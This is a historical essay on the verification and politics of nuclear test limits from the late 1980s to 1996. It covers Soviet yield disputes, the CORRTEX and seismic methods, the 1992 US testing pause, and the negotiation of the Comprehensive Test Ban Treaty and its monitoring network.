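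In June 1988 William Burns, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the evidence of Soviet violations had grown stronger. When members asked him to explain, he treated the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation, saying that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and "that is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty.

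The official position slowly softened. By August 1987, according to Evernden and Marsh, the government was moving towards the larger correction. In February 1990, President Bush's administration reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That September, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reported the conclusions of a two-year review that used secret evidence. The committee ruled out any major violation. It concluded that the Soviets had either complied or exceeded the limit slightly a few times, and it saw no clear military reason for slight violations.

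Later data also support a correction for geology. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a new formula, fitted to tests at Semipalatinsk itself, very closely matched the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The obvious way to settle the argument was to put instruments inside the Soviet Union. In 1979, during the talks on a full ban, American negotiators had proposed installing a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States would no longer export the equipment.

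On 25 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organization, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By August they had set up three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, as NRDC scientist Thomas Cochran told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990). Scientists from the University of California and the University of Nevada worked there with colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth.

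The stations opened during a Soviet moratorium, so at first they had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of 9, 20 and 9 tons in Kazakhstan. The 20-ton shot gave the weakest signal because it blew out at the surface, according to Khalturin and colleagues' list.

Stations 200 to 650 kilometres away picked up strong high-frequency waves from these small blasts. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this important for a full ban, because a large cavity weakens low frequencies much more than high ones. By the usual estimate, a cavity weakened a test's signal by a factor of 70, but at high frequencies the factor would probably fall below ten. Stations close enough to record those waves would make a small test much harder to hide.

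In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey take over this work and install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. That year Barker complained to senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from stations in the Soviet Union with its own preferred method would serve no practical purpose. It also said that seismologists had too little data to prove their accuracy.

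In April 1988 a consortium of American universities reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy. This time the Geological Survey took part, and the US government paid the American costs. By July 1990 four stations were operating, and the two sides planned many more.

### The cable method

Reagan's preferred method was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how much cable is left from one instant to the next, which shows how fast the shock wave is growing. Analysts work out the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

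The method has an advantage because the signal does not have to cross a continent. It could also confirm the calibration yields that the two governments were to exchange under the original treaty. Many experts doubted the value of those figures without an independent check.

In 1986 the administration promised that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. It based this estimate on four trials in Nevada. Like seismology, CORRTEX infers the yield from ground motion, though officials called it "direct". According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also had to choose the right few milliseconds of the record. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one interval gave an average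 of 110 kilotons and a narrower interval gave 60.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the Office's study was "flawed" but gave no technical reasons, even when the committee asked for them in writing. The chairman took the unusual step of criticizing the witnesses in a foreword to the published hearing.

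CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because someone has to lay the cable before the explosion. It could therefore monitor a cap on yields but not a full ban. In-country seismic stations could help monitor both.

### Two explosions, two sets of instruments

In September 1984 Reagan proposed that each side send observers to the other's test site to measure a test. The Soviets agreed to a version of this in December 1987, after weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva. On 30 May 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed an agreement in Moscow on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one bomb while scientists from both sides measured the yield at the site. Under the same arrangement, each government gave the other the yields of five past tests.

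The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Kazakhstan for it, according to a photo caption in Lab-to-Lab's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, part of an archive on cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories. According to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, a local resident asked whether this was war when a huge American cargo plane landed near the site.

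| Test | Estimate from cables at the site | Estimate from distant seismometers |
|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge, Nevada | 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the Washington Post | 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS |
| Semipalatinsk | Secret | 113 kilotons, by Sykes and Ekström |

The Kearsarge result embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX, the method they favoured, put their own test above the cap, while the Soviet seismic estimate matched the planned 140 kilotons. A TASS headline reported an American "violation". The State Department said that the test had complied, and it was very probably right, because the CORRTEX cable readings were within 17 percent of the planned yield and the administration had claimed a 30 percent error for the method. But the administration had been slower to allow for measurement error when judging Soviet tests.

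Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* estimated the yield of the Soviet test at 113 kilotons, using calibration curves that seismologists had worked out beforehand. The estimate was very close to the measurements at the site, and the paper concluded that earlier seismic work on Soviet tests and Soviet compliance had been sound. However, one test is limited evidence, and the seismic method was still less precise than CORRTEX was claimed to be. Its uncertainty factor was 1.28 at the 68 percent confidence level, or about 1.6 at the usual 95 percent.

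Outsiders could do little more to compare the two methods, because Washington kept the official results and the five past yields secret. Cochran told the Senate that the Soviets had no objection to publishing them. In 1989, a Soviet journal published yields for many older tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these yields with waves recorded in Norway, and all four fell within the 30 percent error claimed for CORRTEX.

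On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

### The 1990 protocols

On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for both treaties. The yield limits stayed the same. Each side got the right to check the other's larger weapon tests:

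| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site, including the rock around the explosion |
| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the yield with cables at the site and with seismometers at agreed stations in the testing country |

The testing country had to announce such tests early enough for foreign teams to install their equipment. The United States could take seismic measurements at stations in Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. The protocol for peaceful explosions also allowed cable measurements above 50 kilotons, a lower threshold than the one set in 1976.

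The thresholds were set far below 150 kilotons to catch tests muffled in underground cavities. Under the old terms, a government could hide a 300-kiloton test by halving its apparent yield. Under the new terms, it had to make the test look smaller than 35 kilotons, or foreign inspectors could come and find the cavity. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that a suitable cavity would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build and might still be discovered, and no government witness expected the Soviets to try.

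A Bilateral Consultative Commission would deal with how the protocol worked in practice and could change some of its technical rules. The senators worried that the commission might weaken important provisions without their consent. They also worried that Soviet inspectors visiting Nevada might spy, so the committee wanted escorts, baggage searches and devices to stop instruments from picking up more about a bomb than its yield.

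The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Senate's leaders had agreed not to allow amendments to the resolution, which endorsed both continued testing and negotiations for a full ban. Bush had asked the Senate to endorse the 1963 safeguards for these treaties too, including a vigorous test programme. His administration also insisted on a period of experience with the new rules before it would consider further limits, but did not say how long that period should last.

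### Practice or delay?

Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was largely spurious and served to put off a full ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving office, that some of his former colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. These officials reasoned that the more time negotiators spent on methods irrelevant to a full ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. White House officials privately told Scientific American much the same. Neither author was neutral, since van der Vink worked for the consortium installing the seismic stations and Paine for the NRDC. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, so his account is strong evidence of what some officials intended.

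The tactic's effect on the outcome is less clear. Reagan's administration had said since 1982 that a full ban was against American interests. If it had adopted the right correction in 1981, the Senate might have ratified the treaties years earlier, but the administration would still have refused to negotiate a full ban. The Soviets also went along with CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that they had not wanted to offend the United States while the two countries were negotiating cuts in nuclear and conventional forces.

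The United States and the Soviet Union more plausibly lost the chance to agree on a lower cap. The Office of Technology Assessment described a plan in which they would start with a limit of about 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, and build a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons. They would then lower the limit as experience showed that the network worked. Senator John Glenn favoured a similar plan that began at 15 kilotons. Neither plan needed CORRTEX, and both would have given the two governments practice in finding small tests, but they instead spent years on measuring large ones more exactly.

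The main evidence that the dispute was useful practice comes from 1986 onward. The intelligence committee did not believe the Soviets had cheated seriously, but it thought Washington's inability to settle the question justified stricter protocols. By 1990 the Soviet Union had accepted foreign inspectors at its weapon test sites, which would have been hard to imagine ten years earlier. In Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalls that he considered the trust between the two teams the most important result of the 1988 experiment. The laboratories then worked together for more than 20 years.

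Still, the seismic stations were better preparation for a full ban than visits to announced tests. They grew out of a private agreement that the White House had declined to build on in 1987. Cochran put the cost of running the network for a year at a fraction of the cost of a single cable measurement in the Soviet Union.

The Americans never used their new rights at a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union held its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaties entered into force.

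## 1985 to 1993: how the testing stopped

Between October 1990 and September 1992 the Soviet Union, France and the United States each stopped testing. Britain, which used the American site in Nevada, had to stop as well. No treaty required this. The Soviet Union and the United States could still test underground up to 150 kilotons, and France had joined none of the test-ban treaties. The Soviet Union had tried to start a joint halt in 1985, but failed.

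### A Soviet pause that Washington did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that year, announced on 29 July 1985 that his country would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The pause would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped too, according to the text the Soviet diplomat Safronchuk sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985).

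President Reagan refused, saying that the United States would join a permanent ban only after it had caught up with Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to him, offering to let American inspectors in to resolve doubts about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the offer made Reagan more willing to talk about a test ban. But on 19 December the White House again rejected a moratorium. Its statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), recalled how the Soviets had ended the pause of 1958 to 1961 and said the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

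The White House still called a full ban a long-term goal, but it attached five conditions: deep arms cuts, much better verification, more confidence-building measures, a better balance of conventional forces, and a world in which nuclear deterrence mattered less. Most of these had little to do with detecting secret tests.

Gorbachev extended the pause four times in 1986. He came closest to ending it in April, when an American test led Moscow to declare itself free to resume. After the Chernobyl reactor accident, he extended the pause again in a television speech about the disaster. Fieldhouse and Norris, in *Nuclear explosions*, count 14 American tests and no Soviet ones in 1986.

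Congress was more receptive than the White House. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted by 234 to 155 to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviets accepted on-site inspection. In October Reagan offered Congress the yield limits of the 1970s instead of a halt. He promised to make ratification of the two treaties that set them a first order of business with the next Senate.

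By December, senior Soviet officials wanted to test again. Their secret memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counted 23 American tests during the pause and warned that waiting longer might harm Soviet security. To keep the goodwill that the pause had earned, they proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987 and to test no more often than before. They also timed the announcement for the Western weekend press. The Soviet Union tested on 26 February 1987 and had carried out 16 tests by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That week the two governments agreed to open full-scale talks on testing. The talks produced the verification protocols of 1990 but no new limit.

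The pause had lasted about 19 months without stopping any American tests. Its most useful result was probably that it let American seismologists set up stations near Semipalatinsk. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, reports that this joint work helped Gorbachev win support at home for extending the pause.

### Amending the treaty of 1963

Other governments tried to turn the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) into a full ban through its amendment article. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to propose extending the ban to underground tests. They made the proposal on 5 August 1988, the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary. The Soviet Union supported it, and the United States and Britain opposed it, according to Science for Peace. The network then spent two years collecting the signatures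 needed to force a conference.

Before that conference met, the same dispute divided the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in September 1990. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted the final document to commit the nuclear powers to negotiating a full ban. Britain eventually accepted a compromise text, but the United States insisted on a paragraph giving priority to "step-by-step negotiations" on intermediate limits, with a full ban as the ultimate objective. Mexico would not accept that, and the conference ended without a final document. By then the United States was using the step-by-step approach as a reason not to begin negotiating a full ban.

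The amendment conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991. Since the United States and Britain could each veto the amendment, everyone knew it would fail. Britain sent four officials, the most senior of them the deputy head of its disarmament delegation in Geneva, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. The sponsors did not press the amendment to a vote. They proposed instead that the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, keep consulting governments and reconvene the meeting at a suitable time. No member could veto this procedural decision, and it passed by 74 votes to 2. The United States and Britain voted against, and 19 states, mainly NATO members, abstained.

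The British government said later that year, again in Hansard (1991), that the Conference on Disarmament was a better forum. This body in Geneva negotiates arms treaties by consensus, so Britain and the United States could block a ban there too. Schmalberger noted in 1991 that a test ban had been first on the conference's agenda for more than ten years without any negotiation of a treaty.

Johnson, who coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign at the time, thinks the threat of a second session gave Alatas and his allies leverage in the following years. That may be so, but none of the governments that stopped testing in 1991 and 1992 seems to have done so because of the conference. The conference did not embarrass the two opponents much either, because few newspapers covered it with the Gulf War about to begin. Members who want to tighten a treaty can use such a clause to make the strongest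 parties defend their position, but those parties can still keep the existing limit if they are content with it.

### Kazakhstan closes the Soviet test site

The Soviet halt owed more to Olzhas Suleimenov, a poet. In February 1989, two underground tests at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive material, and Suleimenov went on Kazakh television to condemn them and call for a march in the capital. Tens of thousands of people came. He named the new movement Nevada–Semipalatinsk to link it with the Americans who protested each year at the Nevada test site. The movement combined fear for people's health with Kazakh nationalism and worked with local doctors, who studied illness around the Semipalatinsk site. Johnson reports that Suleimenov is widely credited with forcing Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989.

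The last test at Semipalatinsk took place that October. In November the Soviet parliament resolved to close the site, and Kazakhstan's parliament did the same in May 1990. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, formally closed it on 29 August 1991, days after a failed coup against Gorbachev. In Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon*, the researcher Kamila Smagulova argues that the credit given to Nazarbayev has obscured what the activists did. The dates support her, since testing there had ended almost two years before he closed the site. But in 1991 the testers placed another device underground at Semipalatinsk, ready to fire, and it was still there when the Soviet Union collapsed.

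Moscow's remaining test site was Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, where crews could work for only a few months a year. In October 1990 four Greenpeace campaigners landed there and measured high radiation at old test shafts before Soviet forces arrested them. The Soviet Union went ahead with its last test on 24 October. Its official notice to the United Nations (1991) gave the yield as between 20 and 150 kilotons.

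On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev announced a new testing moratorium and answered President Bush's recent cuts in nuclear weapons with large cuts of his own, which the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* describes. He gave up little by halting tests, because he had already lost his main test site and had not tested for almost a year. The moratorium was also fragile. A leaked memo of February 1992 showed that Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was willing to resume testing on Novaya Zemlya. He backed down after campaigners publicized the memo.

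### France stops too

On 8 April 1992 President Mitterrand suspended French testing. This surprised almost everyone, apparently including the French military, which was preparing that year's tests in the Pacific. The Greens, who had made a test ban one of their priorities, had just won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections in which Mitterrand's Socialists did badly. Greenpeace had also published evidence of radioactive leaks from the French test site.

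Mitterrand may not have meant to stop for good. He said a few days later that if the other nuclear powers were stubborn, France would have to go on providing for its defence. Johnson thinks Mitterrand probably expected them to keep testing, which would have let France take credit for the pause and then resume. France did resume briefly in 1995. But in the spring of 1992, his decision to pause greatly helped the American senators who wanted a halt.

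### The law of 1992

Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator, had supported a freeze on nuclear weapons since the early 1980s. After the French announcement, he gathered 53 co-sponsors for a testing pause. His main partners were George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, and James Exon, a Democrat who had reportedly been shocked by the devastation at the Nevada site. In June, the House had already voted 237 to 167 for a one-year pause, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992). The Senate followed on 3 August with a vote of 68 to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour, as the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported.

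Bush had threatened a veto, so Hatfield put the pause into two bills. Negotiators from the two houses dropped it from the defence bill, but it stayed in the energy and water spending bill. That bill also contained money for the Superconducting Super Collider, an $8 billion particle accelerator in Bush's home state of Texas, and the presidential election was a month away. Bush signed it on 2 October. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called the testing clause "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law allowing a modest number of tests.

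U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) set these limits:

| Period | American tests allowed |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 5 in each reporting period and 15 in total |
| After 30 September 1996 | None, unless another country tests after that date |

To use any of the 15 tests, the president had to send Congress a report with a schedule of tests and a plan to achieve a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996. He then had to wait 90 days, during which Congress could reject the report. With narrow exceptions, the tests could check only warheads that were getting modern safety features, such as less sensitive explosive or a fire-resistant core. One test in each period could check a weapon's reliability, if the president certified that it was vital to national security and Congress did not object. Britain could also conduct one test per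 period, which counted toward the total.

These terms made the 15 tests less attractive than they looked. The government could run a safety test only if it planned to install the improvement in the arsenal, which meant spending a lot of money and changing how the armed forces handled some warheads. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had obtained a promise of continued testing in return for a partial ban, but in 1992 the testers got only a small allowance with an end date.

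The end-date clause is still in the U.S. Code section *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but it no longer bans U.S. tests because other countries have tested since 1996.

The United States carried out its last test, Divider, on 23 September 1992, the day before Congress finished work on the bill. Britain already had a device in a shaft in Nevada and at least two more tests planned for its new Trident warhead, but it carried out none of these tests.

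### Clinton extends the pause

Few people in Washington expected the pause to outlast its nine months. Bill Clinton had campaigned for a full ban, but in February 1993 Robert Bell, a member of his National Security Council staff, favoured a treaty that would still allow tests of up to a kiloton. Bell said that nobody supported extending the pause. When senior officials met to discuss it, only Thomas Graham, the deputy head of the disarmament agency, argued that the tests were unnecessary and should not put at risk the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it.

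Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, oversaw the weapons laboratories and asked for time to hear the evidence. Most laboratory officials told her they wanted more tests, while outside scientists such as Frank von Hippel said safety did not require them. She sided with the outside scientists. The secretaries of defense and state still wanted the 15 tests, which they regarded as part of a deal with Congress, so the administration remained divided.

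On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the pause until at least September 1994, provided that no other country tested. Clinton (1993), in *The President's Radio Address*, acknowledged that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability. He thought the harm would outweigh these benefits, because testing would undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume their own tests.

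China tested anyway on 5 October. VERTIC, a small British research group, identified the test from public satellite images and seismic data and published the details within hours. The Chinese government first said it was an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. Clinton had said he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested, but the United States did not test again.

Ernest Moniz, a later energy secretary, credited the American law with prompting other countries to stop testing (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, 2022). The Soviet Union and France had stopped first, but both had kept open the option of resuming, and the law made that harder to justify.

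### The treaties and the end of the Cold War

Verification had been a main objection to a full ban since 1958. It was among Reagan's conditions in 1985, but when Bush objected to the law of 1992, he wrote only about keeping weapons safe and reliable. Johnson credits this change less to the 1990 protocols, which covered only announced tests, than to the private American seismic stations in Kazakhstan. She thinks the stations weakened the verification argument so much that the laboratories turned to safety and reliability instead. Bush's silence on verification is limited evidence of this change, because he was objecting to a limit on American tests, which the United States did not need to verify.

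The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more plausible reason for the halt in testing. Both Graham and Clinton gave the spread of nuclear weapons as a reason not to test, and the failed conference of 1990 had shown how much some members cared about the 1963 promise of a full ban. That promise became much more useful as leverage once the nuclear powers needed other countries' votes to extend the treaty in 1995.

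The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than any treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that it reduced the need for improved warheads and increased the pressure for a ban. In July 1992 Bush cut back the American test programme because the security situation had changed. The Soviet collapse also left the main Soviet test site outside Russia. But the end of the Cold War did not stop testing by itself. Nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Bush and the British government still wanted to test, and China continued testing. The United States stopped because Congress voted for it and Bush did not want to lose the bill.

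During the Soviet testing pause of 1985 to 1987, the LTBT was in force, both governments said they were observing the yield cap, and Gorbachev was offering inspections, but the United States kept testing. This is good, if rough, evidence that the partial treaties were not enough to bring about a halt, even with a willing partner. It cannot show whether they were necessary, because too much changed at once between 1987 and 1992, when the two governments settled their dispute over yields and the Cold War ended. France is the clearest case of a country that stopped without being bound by any test-ban treaty, but its pause was also the first to end.

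## 1994 to 1996: negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban

When 38 governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva in January 1994, they already had a way to monitor it. A group of scientists had been designing and trying out a worldwide seismic network since 1976, even though nobody was negotiating a ban for most of that time.

### Three trials of a network

Sweden had proposed the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, which met in Geneva under the disarmament conference until 1996. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the group as an attempt to make at least partial progress while governments disagreed over verification. Johnson adds that the non-nuclear states behind it wanted to rebut the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests.

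The group met once or twice a year and could not negotiate anything. Scientific institutes in many countries supplied most of its labour and money. It ran three worldwide trials.

In the first, in 1984, stations mainly reported a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and size. Console's *The GSE Story* describes this as the group's initial concept of data exchange. The stations sent the figures over the telecommunication system that weather services use. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, no earlier trial had used that system regularly, and this one produced working procedures for the stations and data centres. But an analyst with only these figures could not check whether someone at the station had misread the signal.

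In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recorded waveforms as well, and the second trial, in 1991, included them, again with the weather organization's help. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) shows that it was also looking at satellite links. The group then revised its design and used the third trial to test whether a network could collect, distribute and process data quickly under realistic conditions. That trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the treaty talks.

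Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismology the most developed of the treaty's monitoring methods. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and so was judging his own work, but the design of the treaty's monitoring system supports his view. The treaty's data centre followed an American prototype in Virginia, and planners modelled the other monitoring networks on the seismic one. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist and a member of the group from the start, coordinated the design of the whole system, work that none of the partial treaties had called for.

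### The price of a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in the spring of 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted it to last indefinitely. Other members preferred a fixed term or renewable terms, so they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

Many non-aligned states wanted a finished test ban before they voted. Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, who chaired the talks in 1994, prepared a complete draft that summer, but France, Britain and China objected before anyone had seen it. France wanted no decisions on testing before its election in May 1995, and its ambassador reportedly threatened to leave the talks. Marín Bosch gave up, and September 1996, the date in the 1992 American law, became the new target.

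The nuclear powers still needed votes, and they made concessions before the conference. In January 1995 the United States dropped a proposal to let members leave the test ban easily after ten years. On 6 April, at the last Geneva session before the conference, Britain withdrew a proposal to permit occasional safety tests, and France did not object.

On 11 May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent. In the same package of decisions, they set a target of "no later than 1996" for completing the test ban and called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" until it entered into force. These were political commitments, with no penalty for breaking them.

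Four days later China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons. It had planned the test for early May, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers said they had persuaded it to wait. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the Pacific. Iran's ambassador said that the nuclear powers' wish for a permanent treaty had deterred testing better than their moratoria had. The timing of China's test supports his view, but France had been waiting for its election anyway.

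The bargain kept some of its force after the vote. France and China both said they would accept a ban in 1996, and both signed it. But China had already named that year in 1993, so the conference probably did more to discourage countries from missing the deadline than to set it. France stopped testing in January 1996 after a series of six tests, and China stopped after a final test on 29 July. The French tests prepared the country's laboratories to maintain its weapons without testing, much as the American laboratories had rushed through their large tests before the yield cap of 1976.

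### How small an explosion to allow

All five recognized nuclear powers said they wanted a comprehensive treaty. Among themselves they bargained over which small explosions it should leave alone. Johnson gives their positions in 1994, as far as outsiders could learn them:

| Country | Largest yield it wanted to keep allowed |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
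| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | Named no figure; others expected about 500 tons |

The American figure came from a safety standard, under which a warhead counted as safe if a sharp blow had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain, France and Russia wanted the treaty to allow hydronuclear experiments, which squeeze bomb material just enough to set off a very small nuclear explosion. The higher limits would have allowed much more than safety checks. Cochran and Paine of the NRDC argued that with 100 to 200 tons, designers could study fusion and partly test new primaries.

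In June 1995 it emerged that the Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons. Robert Bell of the National Security Council supported this as a way to end the dispute among the five. The Energy Department and the disarmament agency opposed it. O'Leary, the energy secretary, commissioned a study from JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the government. In a report made public on 4 August, JASON concluded that explosions below a kiloton would help only marginally in keeping the stockpile safe.

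Critics of small tests now also cited verification, arguing that permitted experiments at a test site would look much like preparations for a forbidden test. They were replying to some officials who had said in 1994 that the treaty should allow tests with very low yields because nobody could police them.

France moved first, on 10 August 1995, by endorsing a text that Australia had proposed in March. A French spokesman had already confirmed that this meant zero yield. The next day Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, China in March 1996 and Russia that May.

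French diplomats have claimed credit for this breakthrough. Johnson, who reported on the talks for British arms-control groups, gives more credit to public protest. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and 137 members of Congress signed letters asking Clinton for a total ban. She was close to the campaigners and may overrate their influence, but the sequence of events fits her account, at least in Clinton's case. Setting the limit at zero also resolved a dispute among the five nuclear-weapon states. The limits they wanted differed by a factor of more than 100,000, and no figure in between would have satisfied them all.

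The delay that France, Britain and China caused in 1994 worked against them here. That summer, many delegations would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments to get a treaty before the 1995 conference, but a year later, after the Chinese test and the French announcement, they no longer would. An earlier treaty might well have allowed these experiments and so been another partial ban.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. India proposed a definition in June 1995, but other delegations derided its drafting and preferred to rely on the Australian text with a shared understanding. The meaning of zero yield therefore depends on how governments have said they interpret the treaty. All five powers interpret it as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). This interpretation allows subcritical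 experiments, in which explosives shock plutonium without starting such a reaction. The US Energy Department announced a series of these experiments in late 1995, and Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticized it.

### China and peaceful explosions

China wanted the treaty to ban only weapon tests and allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a technology that might prove useful. Almost every other delegation disagreed, because a nuclear device that can dig a canal can also be used as a weapon. India made things harder for China by proposing that any country that had already carried out a peaceful explosion should have the same right as the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. That would have included India because of its 1974 test.

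In February 1996 Iran suggested allowing a peaceful nuclear explosion if four fifths of the members agreed and someone could show a real civilian benefit. Several governments liked the idea because they expected that nobody would ever meet the condition. Campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could then keep designing nuclear explosives in the hope of meeting it, and support faded.

Canada and China worked out the final compromise on peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty bans them, but any member can ask a review conference to consider permitting them. If that conference agrees by consensus, it can recommend an amendment, which a separate conference must also approve by consensus. A single member can block the change at either stage, but the arrangement let China say at home that it had kept the option open.

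### What Clinton promised at home

Clinton attached six safeguards to zero yield, following the precedent of the four from 1963. The main one was funding for the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the government had set up in 1994 to maintain warheads through computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection. He also promised modern laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, better treaty monitoring and better intelligence. The sixth was that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if his advisers could no longer vouch for a type of weapon critical to deterrence.

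These promises did less harm to the ban than those of 1963, because the laboratories now received funding for work that did not require nuclear explosions. The new funding also divided their scientists. Some still wanted to test, but others now had a stake in the new projects.

But stewardship made the treaty less attractive abroad. Non-aligned governments complained that the most advanced nuclear powers would keep improving their weapons by computer, and Indonesia had wanted the treaty to ban simulated tests too. Russia attached six very similar conditions when it accepted zero yield.

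### What the treaty contains

Members agree not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. The treaty has no time limit, but members may withdraw. A protocol covers monitoring, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

The International Monitoring System (IMS) has 321 planned stations:

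| Network | Stations | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Underground explosions |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Further recordings of the same events |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases | Radioactive debris and gas |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Underwater explosions |

The designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion. Some delegations feared that the nuclear powers would take this figure as permission for smaller tests. Marshall explained that it served only to keep the cost reasonable, and the scientists expected the combined networks to detect much smaller tests. The noble-gas detectors matter most for underground tests, because gases such as xenon can leak out even when the rock traps the solid debris. The detectors also make it riskier to hide a test in a cavity. China objected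 to the cost of the detectors but accepted them in the final bargaining.

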